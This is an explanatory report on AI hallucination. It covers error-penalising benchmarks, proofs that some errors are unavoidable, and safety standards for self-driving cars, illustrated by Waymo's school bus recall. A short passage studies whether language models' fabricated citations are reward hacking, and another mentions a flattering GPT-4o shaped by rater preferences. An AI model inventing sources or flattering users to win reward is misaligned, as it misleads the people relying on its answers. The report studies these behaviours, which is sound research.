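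The gains in the third column are small and come from a change in procedure. When the stated penalty for errors was zero, abstaining had no benefit, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the method scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered, even though the questions included the penalty.

The experiment shows that stated penalties would favour a method that reduces errors, but not how models would behave if developers trained them on questions that state penalties. Kalai and colleagues concede that hidden scoring is closer to everyday use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be.

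### Where current models stand

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that already penalises errors. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields. Models have no access to search, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The test reports three figures:

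- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses a penalty of 1.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including partly correct answers and abstentions.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which means it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Of the 21% it fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to about 57%, which is its hallucination rate.

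Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third at 8%. The rankings differ because the hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model gets right. A model that answers few questions correctly can still do well on it by declining often, as a hypothetical comparison on 1,000 questions shows.

| | Fable 5.2's rates | Small, cautious model (invented) |
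|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 100 |
| Wrong | 120 | 72 |
| Partly correct or declined | 90 | 828 |
| Net score | 67 | 3 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |
| Wrong answers per 100 right or wrong ones | 13 | 42 |

The small model has a much lower hallucination rate, but there is far more reason to doubt its definite answers. According to OpenAI's summary, it can be easier for a small model to identify its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned some has to estimate its confidence for each question.

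Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model has the lowest hallucination rate among those that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Its low rate is therefore not due to ignorance alone. At that accuracy or higher, it can be wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2.

Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. With a penalty of 1 per error, Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would give Fable 5.2 a score of −29 and Gemini 4 Carbon at least +24. Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty, but the published test does not measure that.

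Models have improved quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%, so it was wrong on about 31% of all questions. Its hallucination rate was about 49%, lower than Fable 5.2's. Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers because it answers many more questions correctly, not because it declines more readily. The comparison is approximate, since version 1.1 of the test removed questions that had become too easy.

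### What search tools change

A model that can search the web no longer depends on its training data for facts. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

The researchers' own test, which is harder, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two further questions in the same conversation. The model must cite sources for its claims, except in programming, where the researchers check whether the software packages and functions it names exist. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2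 Thinking with search.

When models can search, many of the remaining errors are misreadings of a source. One answer cited a real paper on SimpleQA to claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Errors also became more common later in a conversation, because the models built on their earlier mistakes.

These percentages are not comparable with those of AA-Omniscience. Outside programming, Fan and colleagues divide an answer into claims and count each one that its cited source does not support, even if the claim is true. Their automatic judge agreed with human readers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The models they tested are also older than the current leaders.

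Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) also reports that basing answers on documents has begun to improve accuracy, "but not 100%". Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a test that counts only correct answers still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing convincing, as Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2025 version.

### Whether incentives are the right explanation

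Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination results from the transformer, the design behind most current language models, rather than from incentives. A transformer learns which tokens tend to occur together and has no access to the world, so where its data are sparse it invents details that fit the pattern. In their view, the model "is not choosing to guess" and cannot detect that it lacks a basis for an answer, so rewards can change only its surface behaviour. They propose an external program that checks claims and makes the model abstain when the program cannot confirm them. They report that their version never abstained wrongly.

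Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining leads to errors, but their theorem applies to any model fitted to text, whatever its design. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Some mathematicians dispute how widely that argument applies, but the SimpleQA results are evidence against the stronger claim that a model cannot detect gaps in its own knowledge. Without any external checker, GPT-5-mini declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. Under ordinary instructions, it answered 37% of the questions and was right on 43% of those. When the researchers told it to guess, it answered almost all of the rest, but only about 9% of these additional answers were right.

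The evidence that rewards cause hallucinations is weaker. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gave 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models from different stages of training. The share of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training (the stages after pretraining) and 56.7% after. Asking for citations made post-trained models invent many more, but had no such effect on the three that had only been pretrained.

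This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, but it was not. The verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results.

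Human ratings, like test scores, can encourage models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward signals built from their ratings reflect this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats test scoring and raters' preference for agreeable answers as separate causes. The flattering version of GPT-4o came from a reward of this kind. If these accounts are right, new benchmark rules would leave some of the incentive to guess in place.

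Some false answers do not come from guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can repeat common human misconceptions. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of the same myth may give it a probability of 95%, and a rule that requires 90% confidence would let it through. Kalai and colleagues recognise this source of error but leave it out of their theorem, which assumes that the training text is true. The penalties they recommend are meant to reduce unwarranted guessing and can do little about a falsehood in which the model has high confidence.

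They also admit that sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A biography can contain one wrong date among fifty true statements, and a model can hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. The right penalty also depends on the use. An invented meaning for an abbreviation does little harm, while an invented capacity for a lift could injure people, and a user may ask both questions without mentioning the stakes.

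## Proofs that some errors are unavoidable, and what they assume

Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows for a model that makes no errors, because a model can decline to answer. Some researchers make the stronger claim that every language model, whatever its design, must make some errors. The best-known proof of this is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The proof is valid, but its assumptions rarely hold in everyday use.

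### A truth that differs from every model

Xu and colleagues treat a model as a program that takes in a text and returns a text, and they count each stage of its training separately. They assume that every question has exactly one right answer and call any other output a hallucination.

Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. In a simplified version, every answer is a whole number:

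1. List all the models. A program can produce a list that includes every current language model, because their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.
2. List all possible questions.
3. Write each model's answer to each question in a table.
4. Define the right answer to question 0 as one more than model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 as one more than model 1's answer, and so on.

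| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 7 | **1** | 5 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **5** |
| Truth, first version | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Truth, second version | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Model 2 answers question 2 with 1, but the right answer is 2. Every model on the list is wrong at least once in this way, however long the list is. The last row shows a stronger version, in which the right answer to question n is one more than the largest answer that models 0 to n give to it. Model 0 is wrong on every question, and model 3 is wrong on every question from question 3 onwards, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

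A program that is not on the list can compute the first version of the truth without error, by running each model on its own question and adding one. The result therefore does not mean that some question is too hard for every model. To cover every possible program, Xu and colleagues let the truth depend on the model, so that for each model there is some version of the truth that it gets wrong.

The proof therefore assumes that the correct answers can be chosen to make the model wrong. This is reasonable for a general problem solver, which has to be right whatever rule turns out to be true, but not for factual questions such as the capital of France, whose answers don't depend on the model.

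The proof also assumes that the model answers. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions. But if it answers a question that was not in its training data, the answer is wrong under some possible truth, though not necessarily the actual one.

Finally, the model is assumed to learn only from examples of questions and answers. The result for individual models does not apply if a model also gets information about the truth from a database or a search engine. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, offers a later proof that hallucination is inevitable and lists document lookup as one of two "escape routes".

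### Questions that no program can always answer

Some questions guarantee errors even when nobody chooses the right answers to contradict the model. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* uses this result to show that a model that always answers such questions with yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If a model were wrong only 50 times, an engineer could store the right answers to those 50 questions in a table and use the model for all the others. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

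A program that may decline to answer can avoid these errors. It could run the program in question for a billion steps, answer "yes" if that program stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never be wrong, but it would never answer "no" either, and it would decline to answer about a program that stops one step after that limit.

Other tasks are possible in principle but take too long. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of a given length from a two-letter alphabet, which at length 40 means more than a trillion strings. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, replies that people cannot do such tasks either, and that a model can avoid the error by responding that it cannot do the task.

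### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users see an error only about once in a million questions.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) replies to the diagonal argument with a proof that enough training data can make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are. The proof assumes that the answers in the data are right and that the questions come from the same source as those users will ask later. Both results hold because the diagonal argument is about how many questions a model gets wrong, while this proof is about how often people ask those questions.

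The program in their proof memorises every question and answer, and returns an empty text for any other question. This takes an enormous amount of data, because 26 letters and a space can form more than 4 × 10²⁸ possible questions of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about language, the data any method needs grows exponentially with the length of the question. They don't think real models need so much data, since language has regularities that a model can use.

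They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, including its computing time, and not the limit proved by the diagonal argument. This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues, but it does not show that making errors rare is practical. Even at one error per million answers, a service that answers a billion questions a day would get 1,000 of them wrong, and showing that errors are that rare takes a very large number of tests.

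Bowen Xu accepts the reply for cases in which the future resembles the training data, but argues that a general intelligence cannot count on this. He distinguishes errors of memory, which developers can correct, from errors of generalisation, which no finite experience can rule out. A second model trained to detect errors would also have to generalise, so it would have the same weakness. This is a philosophical argument about induction and gives no error rate.

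Whether errors ever stop can also depend on how many truths are possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language (a set of strings) from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm has to produce a new string from the same language. Earlier work shows that if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an algorithm can succeed with finitely many errors, though there is no limit on how late the last one can come. The 2026 paper shows that this is not true for some larger collections. For any rate above zero, such as 10%, there is a collection for which an algorithm can keep its long-run error rate down to that level but no lower.

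### Errors from going beyond the data

Two proofs from 2026 do not let anyone choose the truth to defeat a particular model. The first extends the work of Kalai and Vempala, who had tied a calibrated model's errors to the facts missing from its data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could escape by giving up calibration. They prove that it almost certainly cannot if it ever produces statements that were not in its training data, which they call innovation. The proof has two conditions:

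- True statements are rare. There are at most *K* of them among a huge number of possible statements.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

If there are *U* unseen statements, each one is then true with a probability of at most *K*/*U*. Suppose *K* is 1,000 and *U* is a million. On average, at most 0.1% of the model's new statements are true. A share that averages 0.1% can reach 2% at most one time in 20, so with a probability of at least 95%, at least 98% of the new output is false. In general, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

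false output ≥ new output × (1 − *K*/(δ*U*)).

In this example, if 30% of the model's output is new, at least 29.4% of all its output is false. More training data does not help unless it reduces the share of the model's output that is new.

The second condition is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen. The framework also defines truth without reference to meaning. A statement counts as true if it can occur in the source of the training data, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it writes a true sentence that is not in Wikipedia.

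Das and Srivastava tested how well the result holds when its conditions are not met. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. People and AI models then judged whether the texts the simple models produced could be reviews. The share of texts that failed this test closely tracked the share that were new. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether this is true of modern language models, and suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce its errors while it continues producing new texts.

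### Errors from limited memory

The second proof, in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026), is about a model that has seen every fact that counts as true and only has to accept those facts and reject everything else. The model still makes errors because its memory is limited.

A simplified scheme shows why. A program can compute a short code for any statement, such as 10 binary digits (bits), and it stores the codes of the facts. When someone asks about a statement, the program compares its code with the one stored in the corresponding place. A fact always matches, but a false statement also matches by chance about once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) times. Guo and Li prove that no method can do better in the long run if false statements vastly outnumber facts. A model that accepts every fact and has *b* bits of memory for each must also accept about one in 2ᵇ false statements.

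A model needs less memory if it declines to confirm some facts. By the paper's formula, a model with 4 bits per fact can either recognise every fact and accept about 6% of false statements, or recognise only half of the facts and accept 0.1%. If the number of possible false statements is unlimited, a model can avoid accepting any of them only if it has unlimited memory or rejects everything. If the number is finite, the model needs a large but finite amount of memory. For example, an exact list of 10,000 valid numbers among all 13-digit numbers takes about 31 bits per valid number.

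The model's confidence does not reveal these errors. Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory minimizes a standard training loss by giving some false statements exactly the same high confidence as the facts. Any confidence threshold that accepts the facts therefore also accepts those false statements.

To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs). The model used 14% to 22% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the accuracy it reached. Much smaller models trained from scratch on random strings also gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones.

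The theorem covers only random facts, which a model has to memorise because they follow no pattern. It does not apply to a model that can look facts up.

### Different wordings of the same problem

People can usually solve a problem however it is worded. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, prove that an AI system that can also do this, and always gives an answer, must sometimes be wrong.

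One of their examples concerns a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ units per second. The task is to choose how long each treatment lasts so that the total time is as short as possible. If *a*₁ is 1/10 and *a*₂ is 1/2, the best choice is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split of the dose is right. A question can give a rate as "1/2" or as a computer program that prints 0.5000… to as many digits as the reader wants.

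If each problem comes in only one wording, there is an AI system that answers all of them correctly. A system that accepts every wording and always answers is wrong infinitely often. Suppose it reads a million digits of two treatments' success rates, finds no difference and recommends only the first treatment. Someone can then write a question in which the rates first differ at the next digit and the second is slightly higher. The question includes the system's own code, which is used to determine when the system will stop reading. The rest of the question is at most about 3,300 characters long in the programming language MATLAB.

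As in the diagonal argument, someone chooses the question to make the system fail. The error in this example would also do little harm, because two almost equal rates give almost the same total time. Bastounis and colleagues point out that similar problems occur throughout economics and engineering.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no second program can always tell whether the system was right, and that a checker using random choices cannot guarantee, for each question, a better than even chance of being right.

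But the paper also describes a system that is never wrong. It works for a set number of minutes, then either gives an answer with a proof or says "I don't know". It needs the time limit because no program can determine for every question whether the search for an answer will succeed. With enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single right answer. If the two rates are equal, it always says "I don't know".

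### What it costs to decline

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Xu and colleagues prove that a model that answers new questions would be wrong in some possible world. The two claims are compatible, because Kalai and colleagues need only a model that is not wrong in the actual world.

A model that is allowed to decline can still give wrong answers, because it has to recognise which of its answers are unreliable, and current models do this imperfectly. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the questions, but most of the answers it gave were wrong.

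A model that declines to answer some questions also gives up correct answers, and it tends to give up more of them with each further reduction in errors. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and its confidence exactly matches how often it is right. It is 99% sure of its answer to 400 questions, 80% sure for 300 and 20% sure for the remaining 300.

| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers lost per further error avoided |
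|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 696 | 304 | 0 | – |
| If at least 80% sure | 636 | 64 | 300 | 0.25 |
| If at least 99% sure | 396 | 4 | 600 | 4 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 99 |

Eliminating the last four errors means giving up all 396 remaining right answers. A system that always declines to answer is never wrong, but it is useless. Bowen Xu gives an example of what a model would lose by answering only from memory. If it were told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*, it would have to say "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2.

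### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a system can produce something new and still exclude a whole class of errors. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of several major theorems, and those proofs passed this check.

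The guarantee does not depend on how the AI system found the proof. Even if it guessed a thousand times, the kernel rejects every attempt that fails. Someone who accepts the result has to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, and check that the proof does not rely on an extra axiom or a placeholder for a missing part.

None of the limits above prevents this. The system can decline when it finds no proof, so the diagonal argument does not force it into an error. The kernel can distinguish valid new proofs from invalid ones, whereas Das and Srivastava assume that nothing distinguishes true new statements from false ones. The system can also recognise theorems without memorising them, because it can check their proofs. But it may not find a proof, and some statements have none. For instance, the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about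 the sizes of infinite sets.

Lean also cannot check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Suppose someone writes this in Lean using "natural numbers" and forgets that these include zero. The formal statement is then false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system could disprove it, and Lean would accept the disproof, even though Fermat's theorem is true.

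This is a specification error, and a better kernel would not prevent it. The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but the author's intention exists only in ordinary language or in the author's head. Someone could write a second formal version and prove the two equivalent, but both might contain the same mistake. Mathematicians therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and try them on cases whose answers they know. Doing so is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

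### Which errors can be excluded

A system can rule out a type of error if a program can check its answers and the system may decline to answer when the check fails. Examples include invalid proofs and false claims that a program will stop. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the formal question.

Effort can reduce many other errors, sometimes to zero. A developer can give a model more memory for recorded facts or let the model look them up. Careful readers can find mistakes in a formal statement. More data makes errors rarer on questions like those in the training set. Developers decide when to stop reducing these errors largely based on cost.

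Better reasoning or more effort cannot rule out every error if a system has to answer without enough information. Nobody can work out an unrecorded birthday, and no amount of past data guarantees that the future will be similar. A chatbot can decline to answer such questions, but a self-driving car at a junction has to do something, and even waiting may be the wrong choice.

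## Self-driving cars: engineering for errors that remain

A self-driving car that stops whenever it cannot handle a situation may block an ambulance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's fire department counted 74 cases of driverless taxis interfering with its work.

Makers of self-driving cars therefore release vehicles that will sometimes act wrongly even when nothing in them is broken. Safety engineers try to find the dangerous errors, make them rarer, and decide whether the risk that remains after all protective measures (the residual risk) is small enough to accept.

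### Why looking for faults was not enough

The main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. Engineers list the ways a part could fail and rate each resulting hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The rating determines how much protection the part needs.

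This method suits hardware, because manufacturers can measure how often a part breaks. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, not random. They have a definite cause in the design, and only a change to the design removes it. ISO 26262 covers such failures too, but it defines a malfunction as a failure or as behaviour that departs from the design intent. Koopman and Widen conclude that the standard implicitly treats a car as safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. The standard's third rating also makes little sense for a car with no driver.

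In one reported crash, a robotaxi was following an articulated bus. The car detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software relied on the front half and ignored the rear, so the car drove into the back of the bus. Checking for broken sensors would not have prevented the crash.

Engineers recognised the gap while revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The result was a companion standard, ISO 21448, whose current version dates from 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and its central term is functional insufficiency. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains the two kinds:

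- An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers stated. For example, they may have written no rule for a police officer who waves traffic through a red light.
- A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera that cannot make out a sign against a low sun.

One kind of flaw is a specification error that can cause harm. The other includes the errors of a learned model that has too little data or too narrow a family of rules. Either can remain harmless for years until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, leads to dangerous behaviour.

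Khlaaf uses lane changes to show how a safety requirement differs from an ordinary one. The ordinary requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn, which it could do by cutting in front of someone. The safety requirement forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

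### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles the scenario safely, and engineers have confirmed this | Engineers know that the car can behave dangerously |
| Unknown | The car would handle the scenario safely, but nobody has considered it | The car would behave dangerously, and nobody knows |

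The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) goes through the process for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. In simplified form, it has five steps:

1. Engineers analyse the intended function and look for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them.
2. They judge whether the risk from each known hazardous scenario is acceptable. If it is not, they change the function or restrict where the car may use it, and update the requirements.
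3. They test the changed system in the known hazardous scenarios.
4. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance by driving on public roads or by varying simulated traffic at random. Any that they find become known, and the engineers return to the second step.
5. They estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that nobody has found. If the probability is too high, they change the function again.

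The search continues after the car goes on sale. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, note that before releasing its cars, the maker must set up a process for monitoring them in use, because new hazards may turn up and traffic rules may change.

They also stress that the areas represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk. One common scenario can cause more harm than a thousand rare ones. Engineers therefore need to know how often each scenario occurs and whether it occurs together with the conditions that trigger an error.

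Suppose a car encounters a flooded lane on one trip in 10,000, and its sensors work poorly on one trip in 100. If the two were independent, both would happen on one trip in a million. But heavy rain both causes floods and disturbs sensors. If the sensors work poorly on half of the trips with a flooded lane, both happen on one trip in 20,000, or 50 times as often.

ISO 21448 does not set a limit for the remaining risk and leaves the maker to choose an acceptable figure. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating that risk.

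### What the standards add for machine learning

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, which self-driving cars use to recognise what their sensors detect. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, fills part of this gap. Engineers use it alongside the two older standards, which still apply to the rest of the car.

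Much of what can go wrong with a learned component lies in the data and the training tools rather than the code. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists the main activities that ISO/PAS 8800 covers: identifying hazards specific to AI behaviour, checking the quality and coverage of the training and test data, monitoring the model while the car is driving, and feeding lessons from the road back into development. A team that builds a pedestrian detector would have to define the range of inputs the detector must handle, such as children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes at night, and show that its data cover this range.

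*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes an important limit of the specification, which assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. For example, a limit on how many pedestrians a car may hit in a given number of miles must be translated into a limit on how many its detector may miss. That number depends on how long each person is in view, whether a second sensor would notice them, and how quickly the car can brake. The paper finds that the older standards do not provide this translation for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

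Newer documents cover related topics. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, lists two from 2024: ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI in general, and ISO/IEC TS 8200, on keeping automated AI systems controllable. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and testing of a complete automated driving system. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* concludes that existing standards still do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

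### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo runs robotaxis in several US cities. In the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. A school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off, and drivers must wait until it has finished. In Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped but then steered around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had by then driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week.

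Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This had caused no known problem at stopped buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path while the bus was still showing its stop signals.

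Waymo gives this sequence of events:

- On 22 September, about a week after the release went into wide use, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.
- In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause and wrote a correction.
- On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the correction without waiting for the next regular release.
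- Between 5 and 17 November, all affected cars received it.
- On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so no cars had to be brought in. The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

The filing mentions no coding mistake, and the correction gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the way. This points to a specification error rather than a bug. Waymo wanted its cars to obey the stop signals and to keep out of the way of buses, but the design ranked these aims wrongly when they conflicted. The trigger was a performance insufficiency, the mistaken prediction that the car was blocking the bus.

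Under ISO 21448, the scenario was unknown and hazardous until Waymo's engineers identified it in October, and the update was then supposed to make it safe. Waymo could probably have prevented the error easily, since it deployed a correction within weeks of finding the cause. The hard part was noticing beforehand that a change to the predictions would make two old rules conflict.

### Violations after the update

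The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. On 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its software changes were sufficient. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, and Education Week (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying the violations had continued after the recall.

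One of these later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

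The software had flagged its uncertainty and requested help, as a cautious system should, but the help was wrong. Kroll and Berzins warn that people often supervise automated systems poorly because they tire of watching, rely too much on the machine, or misunderstand what it is doing. Koopman and Widen count remote support as part of the vehicle for safety purposes. On that view, the insufficiency was a procedure that let one mistaken answer override a correct stop.

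In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations the agency had identified happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total number of violations is not public and that the inquiry is not a finding against the company.

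The timing does not show that the update made things worse. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the update was much longer, so most violations could fall in the later period even if they had become rarer. But the update did not end them. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no citation over a school bus since March 2026. How much this proves depends on how many stopped school buses the cars met, and the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

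### How much risk people accept

Both ISO standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition sets no numerical limit, so manufacturers and lawmakers use more specific criteria.

Under one criterion, which engineers call positive risk balance, a self-driving car is acceptable if it causes less harm overall than human drivers do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard, because it compares the car with careful and competent drivers rather than with average drivers, who include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

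Another criterion, common in British safety law, is that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Even if its cars are already safer than human drivers, a company has to take a further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The criteria can give different answers about the school bus incidents. In the January incident, five human drivers also passed the stopped bus. If people do this often enough, a robotaxi could break the law at many bus stops and still do better than the average driver, but it would do worse than a careful driver, who would wait every time. The faulty priority rule also fails the test of reasonable practicability, because a modest software change could correct it. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall.

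The standards also differ on whether to consider hazards one at a time or together. In practice, carmakers using ISO 26262 reduce each hazard until it is acceptable by itself. But if a car has 200 separate hazards and each would injure one person in every billion miles, together they would injure one person in every five million miles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks. It also covers damage to property and the environment, which ISO 26262's definition of harm excludes.

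Under UL 4600, the maker writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Koopman and Widen point out that the people who write the safety case also define what "safe" means in it.

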